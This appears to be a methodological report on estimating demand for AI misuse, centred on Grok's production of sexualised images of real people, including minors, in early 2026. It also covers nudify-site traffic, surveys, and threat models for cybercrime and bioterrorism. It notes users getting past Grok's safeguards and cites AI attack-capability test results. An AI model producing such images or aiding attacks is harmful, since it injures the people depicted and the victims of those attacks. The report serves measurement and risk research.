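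The figures in the first two rows are closer than they seem. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same was true of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about 53% of its images were sexualised images of women, against 41% for the Times. The remaining gap probably comes from the classifiers and the Times' deliberate caution. Oh's figure is a little under 60% of the hourly average implied by the 3 million, but she measured a single day and used a different definition.

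People already quote these estimates as if they were more certain than they are. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the source's central estimate, not a minimum. The source's definition also includes children in swimwear, so some of the images may not legally be abuse material.

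### Demand when asking is free

The number of images Grok posted in January 2026 is not a reliable measure of misuse demand at a price of zero, because asking was also free in late December, when Grok posted far fewer. Users didn't have to pay, install anything or even find a photo, because the target had often posted one. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and 14 times as many in the next nine days.

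Low cost alone can't explain that jump. The editing feature was new, so some people would have discovered it in January anyway, but publicity and imitation probably caused most of the increase. Each request appeared in public with its result, so anyone reading the thread could see what Grok would do and how to ask.

Some of the requests were jokes. The public figures who appeared most often in Bouchaud's sample of all Grok images were Donald Trump, Musk and four famous footballers. But public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. A man who uses Grok to undress a classmate in a photo because everyone else seems to be doing it has still misused the tool, but he may not have wanted the picture a week earlier and may never look for a nudify site. The January total therefore includes a lot of weak demand that would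 disappear if asking took any effort.

The number of people was much smaller than the number of images. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each. At that rate, 3 million images would mean about 1.3 million people. The true number is probably lower, because a sample includes only some of each user's images and so understates how many each person made. At 20 images each, the total would be 150,000 people. Even 1.3 million would be under 0.3% of X's more than 500 million users, although many of them may not have known about the feature.

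The episode could help calibrate search data. Grok's posts are timestamped, so a researcher could plot requests by the hour next to the Google Trends index for related phrases. If searches rose before the requests did, they may have come from people who wanted to use the feature. If they rose days later, when newspapers reported the story, they probably came mostly from people reading the news.

### After the restrictions

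On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate and everyone else had stopped, the number of images would have fallen by 78%.

The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics takes this as a sign of new safeguards, which is probably right, but X announced its technical restrictions only on 14 January, after the drop. xAI may have switched them on early, the craze may have been fading, or subscribers may have wanted different things from other users. The safeguards, the paywall and the end of the novelty came within a week of each other, and the published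 data can't separate their effects.

A fall in public activity on X also does not mean that people stopped making sexual images with Grok. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make them in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still there. Public data would no longer include anyone who had moved from X to the app.

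The best data on what remained come from Fontana and colleagues. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times, and collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. A model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received it. One researcher read them all and confirmed 1,526.

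That makes the model's precision 58%. Anyone who had published its raw output would have overstated the problem by almost three-quarters.

The confirmed cases are 3.05% of the conversations with images, or 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. This range reflects only the uncertainty about consent, and cases the model missed could change the rate more. The researchers tested the model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had not, and reported a recall of about 98%, which implies that it missed one case among the 100 unflagged conversations. The full dataset had over 47,000 unflagged conversations, so if one in 100 was a missed case, the model missed about 470. Its recall on the full dataset would then be about 76%, and the rate of abuse about 4%. This estimate rests on a single missed case, so the number missed could be anywhere from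 a dozen to about 2,600.

The January figure of 65% counted any revealing picture, while Fontana and colleagues' 3% counted only cases with a request to sexualise a real person. The two figures therefore don't show that abuse fell by 95%. The fall AI Forensics reported, from about half to below 10%, is a fairer comparison.

The study also shows how unevenly requests are spread:

| Users with confirmed cases | Users | Cases | Cases per user |
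|---|---|---|---|
| One case | 669 | 669 | 1 |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 5.0 |
| Of these, the nine most active | 9 | 309 | 34.3 |
| All | 839 | 1,526 | 1.8 |

Estimates based on visits or searches need this kind of evidence on the number of events per person. If X had banned the nine most active users, the number of cases would have fallen by 20% and the number of people by 1%. The average of 1.8 per person is too low for general use, since the sample must have missed many requests by the same people. All of these users had paid for a subscription and got past the safeguards, so they may be keener than visitors to a free site.

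### What AI companies' records could add

Fontana and colleagues had to build their dataset from outside X because the company had rejected their application for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. They also chose to analyse only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so the 50,041 conversations exclude people whose requests were refused, even though they wanted to misuse the tool just as much.

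X has the full record, and the European Commission has ordered it to keep its internal Grok data until the end of 2026. If those data include refused requests, regulators could work out whether fewer people asked after the restrictions or Grok refused more often.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also hold such records, but their published reports on misuse mainly describe individual cases, typically what a group of attackers tried to do with a model and how the company responded. These reports can show that a kind of misuse exists, and sometimes that it did serious damage. Calculating a rate would also require the number of accounts or requests the company examined, which the reports generally don't include.

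The total number of bans would not be enough either. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts in one half-year and 20,000 in the next. Twice as many people may have tried to misuse the model, the company may have twice as many users, or it may have installed a better detector. One person who opens a new account after each ban can also add several bans to the total.

The choice of denominator can make the same cases look much more or less common. Fontana and colleagues' 1,526 cases are 3% of the conversations with images, but only 0.07% of all the Grok conversations they collected. The 839 users are 4.2% of those who asked for an image. All of these figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would publish the 0.07% figure.

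Researchers can't estimate rates of misuse from conversations they selected for their content. CIR's *Grok’d* looked at 1,625 requests for abusive images collected on 7 January and found that 72% concerned women. Because the sample contained only such requests, it can't be used to estimate how common they were. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Conversations in a chatbot's own app are normally private, so the ones outsiders can read are unlikely to be typical.

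A sample can be misdescribed even when no content filter was used. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and estimated that at least a quarter were requests for images. AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images. A reader who used the brief's figure as a denominator could be wrong by a factor of up to four.

Better reports from AI companies would still have gaps. A refusal records an attempt, so it is good evidence of demand, but one person who rewords a request ten times can produce ten refusals. People who expect a refusal may never ask. If a company becomes known for strict safeguards, the attempts it logs could fall because the same people have gone elsewhere.

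Many people who misuse AI run open-weight models on their own computers. On the 4chan board that *From Celebrities to Anyone* examined, a commercial detector attributed about 42% of the abusive images to the Stable Diffusion family, and the study attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model. Together, these images and videos make up roughly half of the material. If the attributions are right, complete logs from every closed-model company would not have covered at least that half.

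Company records should be more useful for cybercrime. Hughes and colleagues found that most of the AI adoption they saw on cybercrime forums was of mainstream products, so the requests pass through a company's servers. These requests are hard to recognise, because a request for a customer database or a payment page looks the same whether the business is legal or not. Forum posts could help, because people sometimes explain in them what the software is for. A company could compare the dates when a new fraud method appears on the forums with changes in its own logs, although outsiders could check the result only if the company published it.

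### Asking people what they have done

Surveys can reach people who use any tool, including a private model that nobody else can monitor. They also count people instead of events. In a study published in 2024, Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about synthetic intimate images made or shared without consent. Dawoud and colleagues report that 1.8% of respondents said they had made or shared such images of someone, and 2.2% said someone had done this to them.

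With 16,000 respondents, the margin of error from chance is only about 0.2 percentage points. But some respondents click through a survey without reading it, and some misunderstand the question. The 1.8% who answered "yes" are about 290 people. If 1% of the people who had never made or shared such an image ticked "yes" by mistake, they would account for more than half of that group.

Lying pushes the other way. Making or sharing these images is shameful and in many places a crime, so some perpetrators will deny it even in an anonymous survey. The two errors can be combined:

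true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (1 − d − f)

Here f is the share of innocent people who wrongly say yes, and d is the share of perpetrators who deny it. With a reported share of 1.8%, the results are:

| Perpetrators who deny it | Innocent people who say yes | True share |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.8% |
| 50% | None | 3.6% |
| None | 1% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.6% |
| None | 1.5% | 0.3% |
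| 75% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

These error rates are hypothetical, but none is far-fetched. Surveys can overstate rare behaviour, even on embarrassing subjects where people usually treat the result as a minimum, because the innocent people who might answer wrongly by mistake far outnumber the perpetrators who might lie.

A survey can measure carelessness by asking about something impossible, such as using an app that doesn't exist. If 1% of respondents say they have used it, roughly 1% may also have carelessly answered "yes" to the question about abusive images, which would be more than half of the 1.8% who answered "yes" to that question. Before calculating any results, researchers can drop anyone who claims to have used the invented app.

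False answers are a bigger problem in smaller surveys. In Thorn's survey of 1,200 young Americans, where 2% admitted making deepfake nudes of someone, false answers from 1% of respondents would account for 12 of the 24 admissions. Teenagers who answer as a joke are a particular risk. The same error would distort Common Sense Media's later figure of 8%, which came from a broader question, much less.

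False admissions also distort survey data on the people who make these images. Suppose 30% of real perpetrators used an app, but half of the respondents who admit making the images are careless ones who tick "yes" to everything. The survey would then show 65% using an app. An analyst who used that figure as the recall of app downloads, meaning the share of perpetrators they capture, would underestimate the total number of perpetrators.

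Umbach and colleagues' figure has two other limitations. It covers sharing as well as making, so it may include people who forwarded a fake without using AI themselves, who fall outside this report's definition of misuse demand. The survey also came out more than a year before Grok's users could digitally undress a stranger with a single reply, so it can't show how many people have done so since.

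## Where the indicators agree, where they clash, and how to correct them

Each indicator records a different step between wanting to misuse AI and doing it. Most are wrong in a fairly predictable direction as measures of misuse demand:

| Indicator | Step it records | Unit | Likely error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Looking for a tool | Relative index or rounded monthly volume | Too high after news coverage; misses people who follow links or ask chatbots | Dating a change in interest, next to a control term |
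| Website visits | Looking for or using a tool | Estimated visits or unique visitors | Too high when added across sites | Growth across a fixed list of sites |
| App downloads | Obtaining a tool | Estimated lifetime installs | Far too high for general-purpose apps; misses disguised ones | Checking whether app stores enforce their rules |
| Model downloads | Obtaining a model | File requests | Too high because of automation; blind to later use | Comparing similar models and whom they depict |
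| Marketplace sales | Paying | Reviews multiplied by price | Usually too low | Strength of demand, and prices |
| Cybercrime forum posts | Interest and attempts | Threads or posts | Raw mentions far too high; skilled criminals missing | How people use and rate the tools |
| Requests for abusive images | Wanting a specific image | Posts | Too low for the number of people; repeats inflate it | Targets and motives |
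| Public chatbot requests | Using a tool | Requests or images | Includes much weak demand; misses private use | Requests per person, effects of safeguards |
| Surveys | Use, by people's own account | People | Either direction | Number of people across all tools |

### Where several sources agree

Two counts support each other only if their errors come from different sources. ISD's two traffic counts rely on Similarweb, so a flaw in its model would affect both.

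The evidence that many people want sexual deepfakes comes from three separate kinds of data, so an error in one doesn't necessarily affect the others. Website traffic comes from an analytics panel, the estimates of Grok's sexualised images come from samples of public posts, and survey figures come from people's own answers. For example, bots that inflate a site's traffic don't change the survey answers.

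The newest large survey, by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, covered 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of someone without consent. In response to another question, 18% said they had deliberately viewed such images. Viewers also far outnumbered the people commissioning videos on MrDeepFakes, so two very different kinds of data support this pattern.

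In nearly every source, most targets are women. Women were the subjects of 98% of downloads in the hand-labelled sample of Civitai deepfake models, 89% of Civitai's bounties for real people and 72% of one sample of abusive requests to Grok. The exception is Umbach and colleagues' survey, in which 56% of the people who had shared fakes said they had shared images of men and 41% said they had shared images of women.

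This may be less of a contradiction than it seems. A survey counts each person once, while a count of images or requests gives more weight to prolific users, who may mostly target women. The most common reason for sharing was "for fun/as a joke", which would fit men sharing fakes of their male friends. Careless respondents who answer at random would also pull the split towards even. The survey included at most a few hundred sharers. The sex of the targets also doesn't show who suffers most. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that a fake sexual image damages a woman's reputation in ways that have no equivalent for men.

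### Where they clash

Interest in criminal chatbots was high on cybercrime forums, but Hughes and colleagues found hardly any accounts of useful results. Both findings can be true because people can be interested in a chatbot without getting useful results from it. The interest was also high only in relative terms, since the best-known of these chatbots had fewer than 25 threads about it at any one time in their data.

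The sources also disagree about whether deepfakes mostly depict celebrities. Catalogues of models and videos suggest that they do, while request boards suggest that private individuals are the main targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* explains that earlier research overlooked private individuals because fakes of them are spread across many people, circulate less and attract little public attention. Download counts also underrepresent private individuals, because thousands of people may want a model of a famous actress, while only one may want a model of his neighbour. Umbach and colleagues' survey supports the request-board evidence, as perpetrators most often named current or former sexual partners as their targets.

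A third disagreement is over whether Grok still complied with requests to change a woman's appearance or clothing after xAI restricted it in January 2026. ISD found more than 33,000 posts making such requests in February and 15,000 in March, and said Grok had apparently stopped complying. But Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases in those months in which it still complied. Their evidence is stronger, since ISD's remark was a side observation from a keyword search. Both studies found that people kept making the requests.

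### Errors that most sources share

**Keyword choice.** ISD's keyword search found about 428,000 such requests to Grok over five months. The New York Times cautiously estimated that Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some of those images came from requests of a kind ISD didn't search for, and one request could produce several images. Even so, ISD's list of expected phrases probably missed many people who worded their requests differently.

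**Missing languages.** Researchers' published search terms are mostly in English, so counts based on them underestimate demand in other languages and make comparisons between countries unreliable. The omission can also distort a control group. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* treats 11 Brazilian sections of one site, with about 79,000 posts, as ordinary pornography. These include a section for requests, and any requests for deepfakes in the 11 sections would count as control activity.

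**Private channels.** ISD's monitoring collected 20,653 posts from Reddit but only 525 from Telegram, where ISD separately found two public channels with around 74,000 members each. The gap arises because ISD's software can read less of what is posted on Telegram than on Reddit.

**Bots.** A single account wrote a quarter of the Bluesky posts in ISD's data. Counting accounts instead of posts would correct for that account, but not for the 3,674 accounts on X that together posted links to the same nudify tool more than 7,000 times.

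**Publicity.** News outlets were the largest category in ISD's dataset, and their output rose from 3,307 items in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026 because of Grok. Researchers can easily remove the articles, but not their effect on what other people post. *It Takes a Forum* notes that technical forums also become busier after such coverage.

**Changing platform rules.** A ban can change how people label their posts as well as what they post. If a site starts removing fakes of celebrities, uploaders can drop the word "celebrity" from their tags and keep posting the fakes. A count based on tags would then show a decline even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

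Some operators disguise their apps, which lowers the count of tools, and some boast about commissions, which raises estimates of revenue. Operators also run several domains at once, partly to reach different audiences and partly as backups. ISD found nine domains that shared one IP address and one icon file. Researchers should group such domains by operator before they report how many services exist.

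### Displacement after a ban or closure

In February 2018 Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Ding and colleagues recount that many members moved to MrDeepFakes. Demand measured by activity in the Reddit community would have appeared to drop to zero.

To test for displacement, researchers need to follow several venues for months before and after a closure and estimate how busy each would have been without it. If a site with 1,000 posts a week closes and other sites gain 600 more posts a week than expected, at most 60% of the lost activity has moved to them, and less if some of those posts come from new people.

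Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is the most careful attempt so far. They followed 4chan and two sites, labelled A and B, from November 2024 to September 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and MrDeepFakes closed a week later.

For each section that hosts fakes, they built a synthetic control, a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to follow the fakes section closely before 28 April. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after that date. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had affected that one. If many of those sections diverged from their own controls just as sharply, the original gap would probably be noise.

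| Section | Average gap in posts per week | Rank of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The 4chan result is statistically the weakest of the three increases, since a given board out of ten has a one in ten chance of ranking first by chance alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't rule out that users on Site B just changed their tags.

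They conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without reducing underlying demand. The data show that activity on these sites didn't fall, but they are much weaker evidence of where the extra posts came from. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The three increases add up to more than 4,100 a week. The 4chan figure includes every reply, but Site A's increase alone is more than five times MrDeepFakes' weekly average. Former MrDeepFakes uploaders would have had to become far more active to account for that increase.

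Site A's rise also began in mid-March, well before either event. Because the control sections contain ordinary pornography, better AI tools could have pushed up the fakes sections even if no site had closed. A good part of the increase therefore seems to be due to growth in demand, with an unknown remainder due to displacement.

Bans don't always drive everyone elsewhere. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites studies of Reddit's community bans in 2015 and 2020. About 20% of the affected accounts became inactive after the 2015 bans, and about 15% of affected users left after the 2020 bans. But these users could visit many other communities on Reddit, unlike the users of a site devoted to deepfakes. Some of the inactive accounts may also belong to people who opened new ones.

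Model files can move to another site without their users following. After Civitai banned models of real people, about 5,000 deepfake models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That is about 15% of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. A handful of archivists could have uploaded all of them, so this is evidence of displaced supply. Measuring displaced demand would require the models' download counts from both sites.

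### From 40 million visitors to a number of people

ISD's total of 40.1 million monthly unique visitors to nudify websites adds up the visitors to each site. Converting it into people who want to make abusive images takes three more numbers:

people = summed visitors × (1 − bot share) ÷ sites per person × share with abusive intent

Nobody has published any of the three for these sites, so every input below except the first is an assumption.

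| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed unique visitors (published) | 40.1 million | 40.1 million | 40.1 million |
| Bot share (assumed) | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Sites per person per month (assumed) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Share with abusive intent (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **People per month** | **1.0 million** | **6.4 million** | **25 million** |

The result ranges from 1 million to 25 million people a month worldwide. The true number could fall outside that range, because ISD certainly missed some sites and the traffic estimates also contain errors.

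Of the three assumptions, the bot share affects the estimate least. Starting from the middle column, changing only the bot share gives estimates from 4.8 to 7.6 million. Changing only the sites per person gives 3.2 to 13.4 million, and changing only the share with abusive intent gives 2.6 to 10.3 million. Better bot filters would therefore help less than finding out how many sites each person uses and why. An analytics firm could measure the number of sites per person from its own panel, which records when one person visits several of them.

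Umbach and colleagues' survey gives a different kind of number, a rate for each country. Hedrih reports these rates as 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall rate is 3.2%, below the simple average of 4.1%, so it probably weights the countries by population. Applied to the three countries' roughly 340 million adults, the overall rate implies about 11 million people.

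There are several reasons why this need not match the estimate from visits:

- The survey asked about anything respondents had done since turning 18, while the traffic covers an average month.
- It covered three countries, which the researchers chose because of their high deepfake traffic, while the visitors came from all over the world.
- It included people who shared or threatened to share a fake that someone else had made.
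- It included every tool. Common Sense Media (2026) notes that some teenagers use general-purpose models instead of nudify tools, and adults can do the same.
- It left out under-18s, who could easily be among the visitors. Of the 163 sites that ISD could open from the United Kingdom, only two verified age.
- Someone can visit a site with abusive intent and leave without making an image.

A closer comparison is possible for the United Kingdom. The survey rate implies about 3.3 million British adults. In ISD's data, 1.9% of visits to the ten busiest sites come from the country, and applying that share to the middle estimate gives about 120,000 people a month. The first figure is about 27 times the second, but they could both be right. If each of the 3.3 million had used a nudify site in only one month of the past two years, there would be about 140,000 users a month on average. Many other combinations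 of assumptions would also fit, so this shows only that the two sources don't contradict each other.

Turner reports that in a British survey of 1,700 people commissioned by the police, almost one in six had made a deepfake or would make one in future. This share is far above 6.1% because it includes humorous and political deepfakes and people who had never made one.

### Correcting the counts

The simplest improvement is to report a fixed panel next to an updated one, for both search terms and sites. If an operator moves to a new domain, the fixed panel should count the new domain as the same service. Otherwise the move looks like one service closing and another opening.

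A control category removes growth unrelated to misuse, but one control is often not enough. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's controls could also include a section for AI images of invented people, which would help account for the spread of AI. If posts of real people rose relative to both that section and ordinary pornography, general growth in either could not explain the rise.

Hand-checked samples should include items the classifier rejected as well as those it kept. If a researcher reads 300 randomly chosen rejected items and finds no missed cases, the true rate of missed cases among rejected items is probably below 1%. Even a rate below 1% could mean hundreds of missed cases in a dataset as large as Fontana and colleagues', so the sample of rejected items often needs to be larger than the sample of kept ones.

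**Capture–recapture** can estimate how much a list has missed. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch and tag some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the reasoning behind the basic formula:

total ≈ (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both

ISD could apply this to nudify sites because it found them both through search engines and through links in social-media posts. It hasn't published how many sites it found each way, so the breakdown here is hypothetical. Suppose it found 120 sites through search engines and 100 through social media, with 39 on both lists. That makes 181 different sites, the same total as in ISD's study. The formula estimates that about 308 sites exist, so ISD would have missed about 127.

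This works only if the two lists are independent, meaning that a site on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. ISD's lists almost certainly aren't. Both searches started from the same terms, and an operator who promotes a site heavily will probably do so in both places. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The size of the error depends on the odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of being on one list are for sites that are on the other:

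missed sites = odds ratio × (search only × social media only) ÷ both

| Odds ratio (assumed) | Missed sites | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 244 |
| 1 (independent) | 127 | 308 |
| 3 | 380 | 561 |

An analyst can't estimate the odds ratio from two lists alone. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that, without further assumptions, the number missed could be anything from zero upwards, and develops intervals that allow for some dependence. In the simulations in *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), dependence between lists caused significant bias. An analyst should therefore report the total for a range of plausible odds ratios. The missed sites are also likely to be small, so adding them would raise the number of sites much more than the number of visits.

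Counting people this way is harder, because researchers have to recognise the same person twice. They can do that with usernames on X but not on a board where 91% of posts are anonymous. Heavy users are likely to appear in both samples, which again makes the total too low. Rare groups are also hard to count. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) modelled how an attacker could use capture–recapture to count visitors to a hidden website, and the estimate was far off when those visitors were only 1% of all users.

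Whatever the method, readers need enough information to redo the calculation. A published estimate should state:

- what one unit is, such as a visit, a unique visitor, a request or a person;
- the dates, the countries and languages covered, and whether the total is monthly or lifetime;
- how the researchers found the sites, apps or posts, and what they excluded;
- which figures come from a commercial model;
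- precision and recall, with the size of each hand-checked sample;
- a range, with every assumed value labelled.

Publishing code is usually safe, but a list of working sites or effective search terms could help people find tools for misuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro released their code and data but hid the names of two sites, which they share only with researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Ding and colleagues removed direct links to sensitive sources and offer them on request. A fixed list with coded names would let outsiders check most of the arithmetic without directing anyone to the tools.

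## Using the indicators in threat models

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what route, how often and with what result. Its simplest numerical form is:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 scammers each try to defraud 200 people a year, 0.5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400. The expected harm is $400,000 a year. If there are really 2,000 scammers, it is $800,000.

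An actor here is someone who attempts the harm in question at least once. Many people who want to misuse AI never make an attempt, so an estimate of misuse demand is only a starting point for the first term.

| Term | What demand data can add | What else the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Number of people looking for or using a tool | Surveys and police records; expert judgement for rare attackers |
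| Attempts per actor | Repeat requests or purchases by one account | Incident data that include failures |
| Chance of success | Hints from buyers' reviews and complaints | Tests of what the AI can do, and of what people can do with it |
| Harm per success | Who the targets are | Victim surveys, loss data, expert judgement |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests calculating risk separately for each scenario. This is sensible because an average of the estimates for phishing and for sabotage of a power station would not be accurate for either.

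### Where published models get their numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Their worked example concerns criminals who rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files, and use it against small and medium-sized firms. To estimate how many such groups would exist without AI, they started with all the affiliates (the people or groups who rent the software) and narrowed the number down:

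| Step | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | One third | About 200 |
| Groups that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Groups that both lock and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Groups that break in through software flaws | 29% | About 10 |

The figure of 700 is an assumption, based partly on one ransomware operation that had about 190 affiliates at its peak. The final range is 1 to 40 groups. The researchers estimated attempts per group at 150 a year based on how much work a team could handle, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on how often a team would need a payout. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

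One published count of ransomware attempts in 2022 was 493 million, which would mean about 160,000 for each criminal. The count probably included every phishing email or every scan for weak points. Using it would have made the estimate of attempts per group about 8,000 times too high.

The inputs for actors and attempts in this example came from police and court records, security companies' reports, surveys of firms and expert review, not from counts of searches, downloads or forum posts.

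Such data might have helped with the next step, estimating how AI changes the number of attackers. Nine security experts considered the hardest hacking task that an AI model could solve, then estimated how many groups would attack if they had that model. Their forecasts of human behavior were therefore based on a test of AI capability. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, although that may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

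*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also takes the number of attempts from surveyed experts. Its model is a template for AI companies that want to show their safeguards keep risk low. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, so it can't represent AI attracting new people. But it includes how long would-be attackers will keep trying, a measure of how strongly they want to succeed. If safeguards add two months of work, they will stop someone who would give up after one month but may only delay someone willing to spend a year.

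In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose attack numbers for ten types of crime so that the total cost would match it. Because the attack numbers were chosen this way, they aren't independent evidence of how many attacks happen.

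The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks, as Anterola and colleagues quote them, do not include numbers of actors. For biological weapons, OpenAI refers to "novice" actors and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors", but neither threshold includes their number or how often they would try. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody could calculate without estimating the number of attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no threshold for cyberattacks.

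### Many actors or very few

Demand data are most useful for sexual deepfakes, because many people make them and nearly every attempt succeeds. The number of images is therefore roughly proportional to the number of users. If half the users of nudify sites stopped and did not move to other tools, the harm from those sites would fall by about half. A reliable growth rate is valuable even when the total is very uncertain.

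Biological attacks are at the other extreme. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic. The model combines the number of people at each level of training, the shares who could do the laboratory work and overcome practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the number of deaths.

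| | Without the AI help | With AI coaching in laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. Without AI help, an estimated 0.01 to 0.3 people per million would try in a given year, depending on their training. Righetti based these rates on past cases, other rare violence such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, the spread of extremist beliefs, and a survey of experts and forecasters.

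Changes in a group this small don't show up in measures of public interest. Suppose a million people look up dangerous viruses in a month and one of them is planning an attack. If two more would-be attackers start searching, the number of people searching rises by 0.0002% while the number of would-be attackers triples. Low or flat search figures are therefore little reassurance. A surge isn't good evidence of danger either. COVID-19 drew worldwide interest to viruses, but Righetti cites research suggesting that it did not make biological weapons more prominent for ISIS or al-Qaeda.

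Records of past incidents have gaps too. Public sources list about eight US cases involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending to use it was more than ten a year, over 30 times as many. Police may not disclose foiled plots, so government agencies are better placed than outsiders to estimate this term. Chemical attacks need their own model, but public interest is just as poor a guide wherever few people are both able and willing to attack.

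Researchers disagree about how much of the harm from cybercrime comes from low-skill attackers. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to an AI model with the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, about 73% of it from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk often comes from a few highly capable attackers.

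Counting beginners on open forums covers a good part of the risk if the first view is right, but could miss most of it if the second is. The 73% figure doesn't show which view is right because, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, it follows from how they divided the $500 billion. Until better data is available, it is safer to model the two groups separately and use forum counts only for the beginners.

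### Adoption evidence and capability evidence

Hughes and colleagues, who found little disruption of hacking on cybercrime forums, offer a theory of why laboratory tests predict adoption poorly. A new method of crime has to overcome a skill barrier, then find a way to grow, then get past bottlenecks such as moving the money and dealing with customers. Defenders and competitors limit it further. A hacking test mainly measures whether AI can lower the skill barrier, which ready-made scripts had already lowered for many beginners. They also point out that legitimate companies often take a long time to adapt new technology to their own work, and criminals have less money and less reliable information.

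The opposing argument is that past adoption predicts little when the tools change this fast. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps to complete:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
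| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget, but a tenfold increase improved results by at most 59% in these tests, so most of the progress came from better models rather than the larger budget. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Forum posts from 2023 to 2025 describe criminals using these earlier models, so the posts are weak evidence of what criminals will do with tools that can complete the whole attack.

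The test doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed, because it gives every model the same way into the network. The sample is also small. With two successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

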